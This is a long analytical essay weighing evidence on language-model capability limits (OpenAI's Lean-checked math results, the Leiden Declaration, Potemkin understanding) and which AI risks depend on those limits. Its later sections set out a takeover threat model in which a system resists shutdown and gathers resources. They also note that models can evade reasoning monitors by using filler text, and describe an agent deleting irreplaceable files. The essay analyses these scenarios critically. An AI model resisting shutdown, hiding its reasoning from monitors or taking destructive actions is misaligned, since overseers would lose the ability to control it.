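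The checking was uneven. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised fourteen others (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). These seventeen manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but that figure counts only the problems found so far. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also asked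 OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

Those failures would help show how reliable the system is. The 372 groups equal about 9% of 4,000, but that isn't a success rate, since OpenAI left out results it considered minor and some of the published ones may be wrong. Still, one properly checked solution is enough to refute a claimed limit on what the system can do, if the limit rules out that solution.

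### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the intended one. The code can also differ from the accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof for the Navier-Stokes result doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. This mismatch is a serious defect for a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper, but it matters less to the question of ability, because a system that proves the right statement in code has solved the problem whatever its paper contains.

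The gap between solving a problem and explaining the solution is even wider in a result on Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory "exists", meaning that it can be set up rigorously without approximations. This is the first half of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. Five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, stated the right problem, and they accepted the result on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they hadn't released the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

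Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone. He also said it builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, which was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. This gives some support to the view that language models only recombine existing text, since the result looks like an enormous extension of known methods.

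Another claim from the same day is harder to reconcile with that account. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns formulas made of *n* true-or-false variables in short clauses. A program can check whether any assignment makes the whole formula true by trying all 2^*n* assignments. According to the hypothesis, no method can avoid exponential growth in running time. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that researchers widely believe the hypothesis and have based hundreds of papers on it. OpenAI's model produced what the company calls a disproof, with a proof in Lean. An outside group that includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis took on the job of verifying and explaining the claimed disproof, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

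If the model's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is right, the model reached a conclusion that nearly all the relevant writing in its training text contradicts. That would be strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat the prevailing view. It should also make people a little more careful with unproved beliefs about computation. The theorem that one-pass transformers can't track five objects depends on another such belief, though disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis wouldn't by itself affect that theorem.

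The unit-distance result is enough to show that a system built around a language model can settle a question mathematicians had left open for 80 years, because nine outside mathematicians endorsed the proof. This rules out one limit on what such systems can do, even if we set aside the disputed and unexplained results. It doesn't establish how often they succeed or how much they can do where no proof checker exists.

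### What the mathematicians object to

The best-known protest, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), came out on 2 June, before most of these results. Sixteen mathematicians and scholars of the field drafted it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. It had more than 150 signatories on the first day, according to the Straits Times' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, and the number later passed 2,600.

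Alper and colleagues don't name any result as false. Their first complaint is that current systems can produce wrong arguments that look like proofs, and reviewers struggle to tell the difference. They include formal proofs in this warning because it is difficult to translate between code and the concepts people use. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who heads computer science at Oxford and signed the declaration, said that nearly all mathematical research builds on earlier results, so one false proof can undermine many later ones (quoted in Futurism). The October withdrawals of three manuscripts over one error were a small example.

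They also object that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, and use particular mathematical tasks to measure how well their products reason in general. Alper and colleagues explain why mathematics may be a poor sample of reasoning. Like Gebru and Bender, they point out that training is easier when a computer can check the answers. Developers often assume that skill at proving theorems will carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

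This is a fair objection, and it concerns something people can test. A proof is direct evidence of a model's ability to prove theorems, but only indirect evidence of its ability to give legal advice or diagnose disease. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who co-wrote the declaration, adds that the laboratories are using mathematics to attract investment in a "competition to the death". That commercial motive is a good reason to expect companies to publish their successes and keep quiet about their failures, and so to ask how many attempts they made, though it doesn't make a checked proof wrong.

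Some of what the declaration defends has little to do with ability. Alper and colleagues value proofs partly because they help people understand why something is true, and they want human authors to take responsibility for correctness. A million lines of code that nobody fully understands may meet a criterion for solving the problem but give mathematicians little of what they wanted from a solution.

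### Right definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) question whether a model's test score is evidence of a wider ability. They start from the premise that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake.

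They write an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct one. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for any interpretation a human might hold,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A model may interpret a concept in a way no human would. It can then correctly answer all the questions that would show a person understands the concept and still get other examples wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only façades. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

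"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" measured how often models can define a concept but fail to apply it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, write new ones and edit existing ones. The failure rates were 55% for recognising examples, 40% for writing them and 40% for editing them. The 55% is on a scale where guessing counts as 100%, so the models misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples.

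The researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They relied on examples of mistakes they thought a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. People could also disagree about the answers to some of the tasks, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Without human scores, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between defining and applying a concept is specific to models.

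In a second experiment, models wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged which it was. On the same kind of scale, GPT-4o contradicted itself at a rate of 64%, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so at a rate of only 3%. Such incoherence evidently isn't a fixed property of language models. But o3-mini also did badly, with a rate of 66%, when models had to write questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them and mark the answers.

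Mancoridis and colleagues accept the benchmark scores but dispute what people infer from them. Their argument is strong against anyone who concludes from a law exam that a model could practise law. It also applies to inferences from failure. If models misunderstand things in ways people don't, a mistake that would show complete ignorance in a person may reveal only a narrow gap in a model. The argument doesn't weaken the evidence from a checked proof of an open problem, because the proof was itself the task and nobody needs to infer some other ability from it.

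### The dispute over general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay published in *Nature* in February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist answered yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should treat machines the same way. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises the three levels of evidence they proposed. The lowest is ordinary conversation. The next is expert performance, such as a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is a revolutionary scientific breakthrough. Chen and colleagues argued that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that few humans ever reach the third.

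Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that performance on tasks, however impressive, isn't general intelligence, which they define as flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar surroundings. They accept that models have solved some open problems in mathematics, but they find no evidence that models have this competence.

Their best example is a study in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while models tended to give a confident verdict even when the uncertainty was stated in the material. This is a claim about behaviour, and a hospital or a newspaper would want to know whether it still holds for the model it plans to use.

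Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from its labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Such a forecast depends on what AI systems can do, but also on what they cost and how fast firms change their habits.

Some argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds could do this with new photographs too, but that doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about people. The comparison is useful because it leads to further tests. If a pigeon or a model uses a different process that matters for the task, the difference should show up in some unfamiliar case, and if it never does, it doesn't limit what the pigeon or model can do.

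Some philosophers would deny that models are intelligent even then. In the discussion below *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table, larger than the visible universe, that contains a good reply to every possible typed conversation. He argues that the table would answer perfectly without being intelligent, so good answers alone can't prove intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise traces the *Nature* essay to functionalism, a theory of mind that he doesn't think its authors can take for granted. Maudlin may well be right about intelligence, but his argument, like Searle's Chinese Room, doesn't imply any limit on what a system without intelligence can do.

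### Who has changed the standard?

Chen and colleagues object to theories that are revised after each new success so that they always predict failure just beyond what current systems can do. Some critics deserve this objection. Bender and Koller, for example, said no pure language model could do a simple sum, and critics stopped citing that task once models could do it.

Other critics said in advance what a success by a language model wouldn't prove. When GPT-3 was new, the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, doubted that each larger version would avoid the blunders of the one before. He added that even if it did, this wouldn't show that people use language the way GPT does or that the models were approaching general intelligence. Opponents can argue that his standard is wrong, but he hasn't changed it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can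 also point to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence, which already required an agent to achieve its goals in a broad range of environments.

They accuse enthusiasts of the same thing, saying that enthusiasts have replaced that older idea first with benchmark scores and then with the ability to do a large share of paid work. Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, found a shift within the *Nature* essay itself. The essay starts with a definition that uses humans as the measure, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But when critics mention tasks that involve controlling a body, the essay calls the demand biased towards humans.

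Explaining away an unwelcome result is sometimes reasonable. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) shows that a rational person can keep a belief by blaming an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that connects the belief to the observation. One such assumption is that the test questions weren't in the training data.

Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that language models have a certain limit and 70% sure that a test for it is clean. A limited model has a 1% chance of passing a clean test. If the model isn't limited or the test is contaminated, the chance of a pass is 60%. After a pass, the sceptic should be 74% sure of the limit, and her probability that the test was contaminated should rise from 30% to 79%, so she has good reason to suspect the test. Suppose the model then passes a second test that she is 99% sure is clean. Her confidence in the limit should now fall to about 7%, and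 if it doesn't fall at all, she is no longer responding to the evidence.

The same goes for an enthusiast who blames a failure on a bad prompt, a missing tool or too few attempts. Each explanation is plausible, and researchers can check it by running the test again with a better prompt, the tool or more attempts. If the system still fails, that explanation no longer accounts for the failure.

### Two tests that could change minds

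A test can persuade either side only if that side's supporters settle the details before anyone sees a result. The first test below is of the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models judge too confidently when evidence is missing. The second is of the assumption that success in mathematics carries over to work that no program can grade.

| | A test that could move a sceptic | A test that could move an enthusiast |
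|---|---|---|
| Task class | Decide from a file of evidence whether a claim is true, or decline if the file doesn't settle it | Plan an experiment that would answer a scientific question |
| System | One named model, fixed instructions, no web search, one attempt per file | One named system with its usual tools, a fixed budget and no human help |
| Unseen items | 300 new files, half of them without the decisive piece of evidence | 100 questions that specialists write for the test and keep sealed |
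| Success rate | At least 95% correct on each half | Judges who don't know the source prefer the system's plan to a specialist's at least half the time |
| Prediction written beforehand | The sceptic expects under 80% on the incomplete files | The enthusiast expects at least 50 wins, and accepts 35 or fewer as a defeat |

With this many items, luck is unlikely to decide the outcome. A model whose true accuracy on the incomplete files is only 80% would reach 95% on 150 of them less than once in a million tries. A system as good as the specialists would win 35 or fewer of 100 comparisons about once in 570 tries. With only ten comparisons, it would win three or fewer about 17% of the time, so an enthusiast could reasonably dismiss the result.

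A good result on the first test would refute the sceptic's prediction for that task, and a bad result on the second would refute the enthusiast's prediction for that system. The enthusiast would have to add a date by which some system will pass to make the broader claim that there is no limit open to refutation.

For mathematics, an outside panel could choose the open problems and write the Lean statements before the developer sees them. This would remove doubts about selection and about whether the code states the right problem. The developer would then report every attempt. Witten has already made an informal prediction to start from, about the second half of the Yang-Mills problem, which is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. He believes that nobody has laid groundwork for it comparable to Balaban's for the first half, and "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish"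 he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

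## Which risks matter if models are limited, and if they are not

Some harms from language models require hardly any ability, while others occur only because the models do their job well. A limit on what models can do would therefore rule out some risks but not others, depending on where the limit lies. A model that could never run a company might still write a convincing fraudulent email, so anyone who dismisses a risk because models are limited has to show that they lack the ability that risk requires.

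### Sorting risks by ability

| Risk | Ability it requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biased output | Low | A model picks up associations from its training text whether or not it is good at anything else |
| Energy use | Low | Data centres use power for wrong answers as well as right ones |
| Poor labour practices | Low | Companies hire people to label data and filter disturbing text before anyone knows how well the product will work |
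| Misplaced trust | Fluent writing | Readers imagine a knowledgeable author behind the text |
| Surveillance | Grows with ability | A system that handles more languages and makes fewer mistakes can keep track of more people |
| Persuasion | Grows with ability | Messages that change more minds are more useful to a fraudster or a government |
| Cyberattack | Grows with ability | The system has to find a real weakness and write code that exploits it |
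| Loss of human control | Very high | The system would have to keep pursuing a goal while people tried to stop it |

The risks that require little ability would remain even if models never improved again. In her article on the term "artificial intelligence", Bender describes Diella, a chatbot that the Albanian government set up to help citizens use public services. In September 2025 the prime minister announced that it would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public contracts. Bender argues that such decisions very probably need judgement, and that officials who accept the chatbot's output are avoiding a duty voters gave them. They can do this even if Diella is bad at assessing bids. Bender also mentions translators, who lost work during the excitement about ChatGPT and got offers to correct machine translations for less money. For this to happen, their clients only had to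 believe that the software was good enough.

Some of these risks fit more than one row. A useful product attracts more users, so energy use rises with ability too. Misplaced trust can also persist as models improve. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong. Its users know it is unreliable, so they check carefully and catch 90% of the errors, and 20 get through. A better chatbot gets only 20 answers wrong, but its users have stopped checking because it is nearly always right, so the same number of errors get through.

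For cyberattacks, the amount of harm also depends on the defenders, who can use the same systems to find weaknesses and fix them first.

### What Bender, Hanna and Gebru say about extinction

Most of the harms in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" require little ability from the models, but a few depend on the models working. Bender and colleagues mention recruitment material for extremists and services that write students' term papers. They also cite research in which people extracted personal information from a model's training data, and larger models were more vulnerable. None of these concerns depends on the claim that models have a limit.

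Two years later, the Future of Life Institute used the paper to support a warning its authors didn't share. On 28 March 2023 the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Its authors replied three days later in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

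They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify machine-made text and images, which they said they had proposed in 2021. But they rejected its talk of "powerful digital minds", which they called imaginary. They associated such talk with longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is among the most important things people can do, and said this ideology ignores the people existing systems harm. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products generate.

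In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others, including Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as yet another warning from the industry.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, respond to such warnings in *The AI Con* (2025). The book opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked everyone for their p(doom), the probability that machines will wipe out humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna write that such estimates are "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact", and that they let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while ignoring threats to actual people. One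 of these people was Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in January 2020 after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a picture of a thief. In 2023, the police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours after another false match, when she was eight months pregnant.

According to net.wars' review of *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna see "doomers", who predict catastrophe, and "boosters", who promise a golden age, as two sides of the same coin. Religion News Service quotes the book's observation that nearly all doomers consider AI development good on balance, and that many have built careers on it. Bender and Hanna accept that some signers of public warnings are sincere but think others are helping to sell the technology.

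Bender and Hanna didn't soften their view as models improved. In May 2026 they criticised the American senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI as an existential threat, in a podcast episode titled *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. In November Bender told El Español that doomers and boosters both present an all-powerful machine as inevitable and imminent. She wants laws that protect people from other people who use AI, on subjects including privacy, fraud, disinformation and cybercrime. Some of these harms grow as models become more capable, so her proposals don't depend on the models being useless.

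Gebru was blunter the same month in *The REAL danger of AI*, an interview with the journalist Duran (2026). She said that "magical machine gods don't exist" and that the billionaires who warn about them have financed their development. She reads the warnings as a coded message that the technology will bring utopia if the right people control it and disaster if anyone else does. She also linked the warnings to planned stock-market listings and defence contracts.

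### Which of these reasons need a ceiling

| Reason for dismissing the warnings | Does it depend on a ceiling? |
|---|---|
| Powerful digital minds are imaginary | Yes, if it means that nobody can ever build one |
| Estimates of p(doom) have no data behind them | No |
| Doomers and boosters share the same assumptions | No, but without a ceiling those assumptions may be true |
| People who give the warnings stand to gain from them | No |
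| The warnings divert attention from present harms | No, but how bad that is depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is |
| AI is concentrating power in a few companies | No |

Machine gods don't exist today, but the warnings are mostly about systems people might build later. To dismiss those warnings, Gebru needs a limit on what future systems can do or a reason to think nobody will build machine gods. When reporters ask how she knows there are no machine gods today, she replies that she isn't the person they should be asking. It is reasonable to expect proof from a company that claims to have built one. But governments usually prepare for a flood before anyone can prove it will happen, provided they have some reason to expect it.

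If nobody can estimate p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, that is a reason to distrust any precise figure, including zero. At Schumer's forum, whoever answered 0 had no more data than whoever answered 90%.

Doomers and boosters both assume that very capable AI will be built, and they disagree about whether it will do good or harm. The fact that they share this assumption doesn't make it false, but a journalist who interviews one doomer and one booster hasn't heard from anyone who doubts it.

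A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to look for people who don't share it. Gebru's explanation may well fit an executive who is about to sell shares, but it fits less well with Hinton, who said he left Google in 2023 mainly to criticise the technology freely.

Gebru's concern about who controls the technology doesn't depend on models being limited, and would be more urgent if they weren't. If a few companies controlled machines that could do most jobs, they would have far more power over everyone else than if the machines were unreliable. This would be true even if no machine ever acted against its owners.

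### Do the warnings divert attention?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms can be tested. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give it the most careful treatment in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They found that critics had mostly made the claim in the media, so they reconstructed it as an argument with explicit premises. These premises are that talk of extinction raises investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

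For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the fears of extinction more simply. Politicians continued to address present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Searches for topics in AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations in the field kept receiving funding.

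Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might clean the training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers may want to check the reasoning carefully. It is a good answer to the claim that present harms have vanished from politics. It is weaker on whether those harms would have received more attention without the warnings, because nobody can observe that. A law on deepfakes, for example, doesn't rule out that two would have passed without the warnings. Even if attention grows overall, the time at a particular meeting is fixed, so any time spent on p(doom) at Schumer's forum wasn't available for wrongful arrests.

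A separate complaint is about who sets the priorities, since interest in AI ethics could double without the people affected having a say. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". The DAIR statement calls for a say for immigrants under surveillance at borders, workers traumatised by filtering model output and artists whose work companies took.

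### Harms that occur because the models work

The critics face a similar complaint. In "Polly Wants a Better Argument", Gyges says that people who insist language models are useless draw attention away from harms that occur because the models are useful. If models couldn't write a decent essay, teachers wouldn't have to worry about students handing in model-written work. His more serious example is surveillance. He quotes a claim that the Chinese government uses models for minority languages to monitor ethnic minorities at home and abroad. He argues that whether Americans should worry about their own government doing something similar depends on whether such surveillance can work.

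He also thinks critics lose credibility when they call the models useless. Anyone can try a chatbot, and people who find it helpful may stop listening to those critics about energy use or bias. He shares these concerns and says they have become more urgent since 2021.

The charge is fair against people who say models can't do anything, but less fair against Bender. The 2021 paper already mentioned term papers. Her article on artificial intelligence cites work showing that facial recognition has "life-and-death" stakes both when it is accurate and when it fails. In her February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she advises her audience to ask of any technology whether someone could use it for surveillance or harassment.

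Bender can also turn Gyges's complaint around. She cites a survey by Raji and colleagues, who found that most work on AI, including studies of ethical use and proposals for regulation, assumes that systems work as their makers claim. A regulator who assumes this might ask whether the police should be allowed to use software to identify suspects, without asking whether the software identifies the right person.

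Overestimating and underestimating a model's limits both matter because limited and capable models call for different remedies. Suppose a government scans 10 million messages for 1,000 written by dissidents. A poor system flags 90% of the dissidents' messages and 1% of the others, which makes 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. Most of the harm falls on people the government wasn't looking for. A better system finds the same 900 but makes only one false flag per 10,000 messages, or about 1,000 in total, so the police can follow up every flag. Requiring more accuracy would protect bystanders from the poor system but make the dissidents easier to catch, so protecting the dissidents requires a law that forbids the scanning.

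Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, worry about how the parrot image affects the public. They think it suited early language models but not models that write out intermediate steps, test them and correct themselves, which they call "simulated reasoning". They accept that this differs from human reasoning and is easier to disrupt, but the difference doesn't make it worse at every task. Someone who pictures a parrot might underestimate what a model can do and be less careful with it. They add that the image "might dampen the demand for regulation".

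This is plausible, but they offer no evidence about how the image affects people's opinions. It could have the opposite effect. People demand rules for brakes because brakes can fail, and Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the parrot paper, have called for regulation. The image may affect which rules people want. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a parrot has good reason to support labels on synthetic text and liability for errors, but little reason to restrict the training of the most powerful models. Researchers could test this by describing chatbots to some people with the image and to others without it, then asking both groups which rules they support.

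### "It is a parrot, so it cannot be dangerous"

Anyone who concludes that a stochastic parrot is harmless must assume that a system needs intentions to do damage. This assumption is doubtful even for a model that only writes text, since a reader may follow bad medical advice that nobody intended. It is plainly false when software carries out the model's output.

Suppose a company asks an agent, a system that takes actions over many steps, to free up space on a server. The model writes a command to delete a folder of old files, and the surrounding software runs it. If the folder held the only copy of the company's accounts, they are lost. This can happen whether or not the model wants anything or understands what an account is, as long as it produces a valid command and the company has given the software permission to run it.

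Kempt and Lavie point out that a system's plan can get out of control without malice or a hidden agenda, because a system that concentrates entirely on its task may carry it out regardless of the other consequences. They also see new ways to prevent this. A model that reasons in steps can check each one before it acts, and a separate model can read the steps and intervene. However, researchers have found that some models can do a task with meaningless filler in place of written reasoning, which leaves a monitor no reasoning to check.

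A program can be dangerous without using language. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues took a system for designing medicines and easily got it to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than known ones. The system didn't need to understand what a weapon is to do this. A list of molecules is still a long way from a weapon, because someone has to make the chemical and deliver it.

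Bender would say that people are responsible in all these cases, since people built the systems, gave them access and chose how to use them. That is right, and it matters when a court decides whom to hold accountable. But to prevent harm like the deleted accounts, an engineer still has to know what a system can do before deciding what access to give it.

Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related argument, that AI causes serious harm only in combination with human failings such as careless design, reckless use and weak regulation. If so, reducing those failings would be enough, and there would be little need to study AI takeover. They reply that people may have to study such scenarios to find out which failings are dangerous. They also note that every technological harm can be traced back to a human failing, so advising people to reduce human failings doesn't help unless you specify which ones.

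### "There is no ceiling, so catastrophe is likely"

The opposite inference skips just as many steps. Even if nothing limited what language models could eventually do, a loss of human control would require several further things to be true. Drawing on the account by Swoboda and colleagues, they can be put like this:

1. Someone builds a system that is far better than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion.
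2. Its goals conflict with what people want.
3. It protects itself and its goals, and gathers resources to achieve them.
4. People fail to stop it.

Even if models have no ceiling, people may never build the system. The earlier example of the two kinds of model showed that progress can still become too expensive to continue. Some people expect AI systems to speed up progress by improving their own design, with each version better at improving the next. That would make people more likely to build the system and leave less time to respond, but this prediction about the speed of improvement also needs evidence.

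AI systems might have goals that conflict with ours, the argument goes, because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She may be right, but knowing what people value is different from acting on it, since a fraudster can know exactly what his victims want and still cheat them.

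Being switched off makes almost any goal harder to reach, so a system that plans well may find reasons to avoid it, whatever its task. The third step therefore doesn't require a will to live. How strongly real systems would act on such reasons depends on their training, so we can't determine it from the general argument.

Critics who accept everything else still have a strong case against the fourth step. Steven Pinker said the way to avoid a malevolent, tamper-proof computer was not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips until machines ran the whole economy, and that people could change course many times before then. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. But by 2023 he saw an existential risk, mainly from people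 misusing AI.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that people would have little chance once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and shape public opinion. This follows if it is far better than people at everything, which is how they define superintelligence. A system with limited ability to persuade might still need many people to cooperate. So the reply is strongest for an unlimited system, and it doesn't count against Pinker's advice, which applies before anyone has built such a system.

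People who agree that there is no ceiling can still reach very different conclusions about the four steps. If each step has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability of all four is about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is one in 10,000. These figures don't include other routes to disaster, such as a small group using AI to make a biological weapon, which wouldn't require the system to have conflicting goals.

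### What uncertainty does to priorities

Few people can be certain either way about a ceiling, and even a small doubt changes the calculation. Let *c* be the probability of a ceiling low enough to rule out a loss of control, and *q* the probability of a catastrophe if there is no such ceiling. If the catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, and a safety programme would cut its probability by a fraction *r*, then

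expected saving = (1 − *c*) × *q* × *L* × *r*

Suppose a government has money for one of two programmes. The first is sure to prevent 10 units of present harm, such as wrongful arrests. The second reduces the risk of catastrophe. Let *L* be a million units, *q* be 5% and *r* be 0.1%. These numbers are invented to show how the quantities combine.

| Probability of a ceiling | Expected saving from the catastrophe programme | Saving from the present-harms programme |
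|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 90% | 5 | 10 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 10 |

Someone who is certain that language models have a limit sees no value in work on catastrophic risks. If she were 90% certain, she would still fund work on present harms first, but she could no longer call work on catastrophic risks a waste of money. Below 80%, she would fund work on catastrophic risks first.

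The result depends just as much on the other numbers. If *q* is 0.5% instead of 5%, the catastrophe programme saves at most 5 units, and work on present harms comes first even if there is certainly no ceiling. But if someone values the loss at a billion units, the programme saves 50 units even when the probability of a ceiling is 99.9%. A large enough guess about the loss can therefore outweigh almost any evidence about the models, so Bender and Hanna's complaint about numbers without data is a serious objection here. Rejecting longtermism makes *L* smaller, since future generations count for less, but extinction would still kill everyone alive at the time.

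The formula also shows why p(doom) is a poor summary of what somebody believes. It combines (1 − *c*) and *q* in one figure. A sceptic who is 98% sure of a ceiling, but thinks catastrophe would be 50% likely without one, has a p(doom) of 1%. So does an engineer who sees no ceiling but trusts that safeguards will work 99% of the time. If a model then does something the sceptic thought impossible, and her confidence in a ceiling drops to 50%, her p(doom) rises to 25%. The engineer's stays at 1%, though he would change his mind if the safeguards failed.

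Some measures are worth having whatever the value of *c*. A company that was legally responsible for what its agents do would have a reason to restrict their access to its servers, whether it expected them to make mistakes or to outwit it. Disclosing training data, as the DAIR statement demands, would help people trace biased output and help outsiders judge whether a model's test results reflect real ability.
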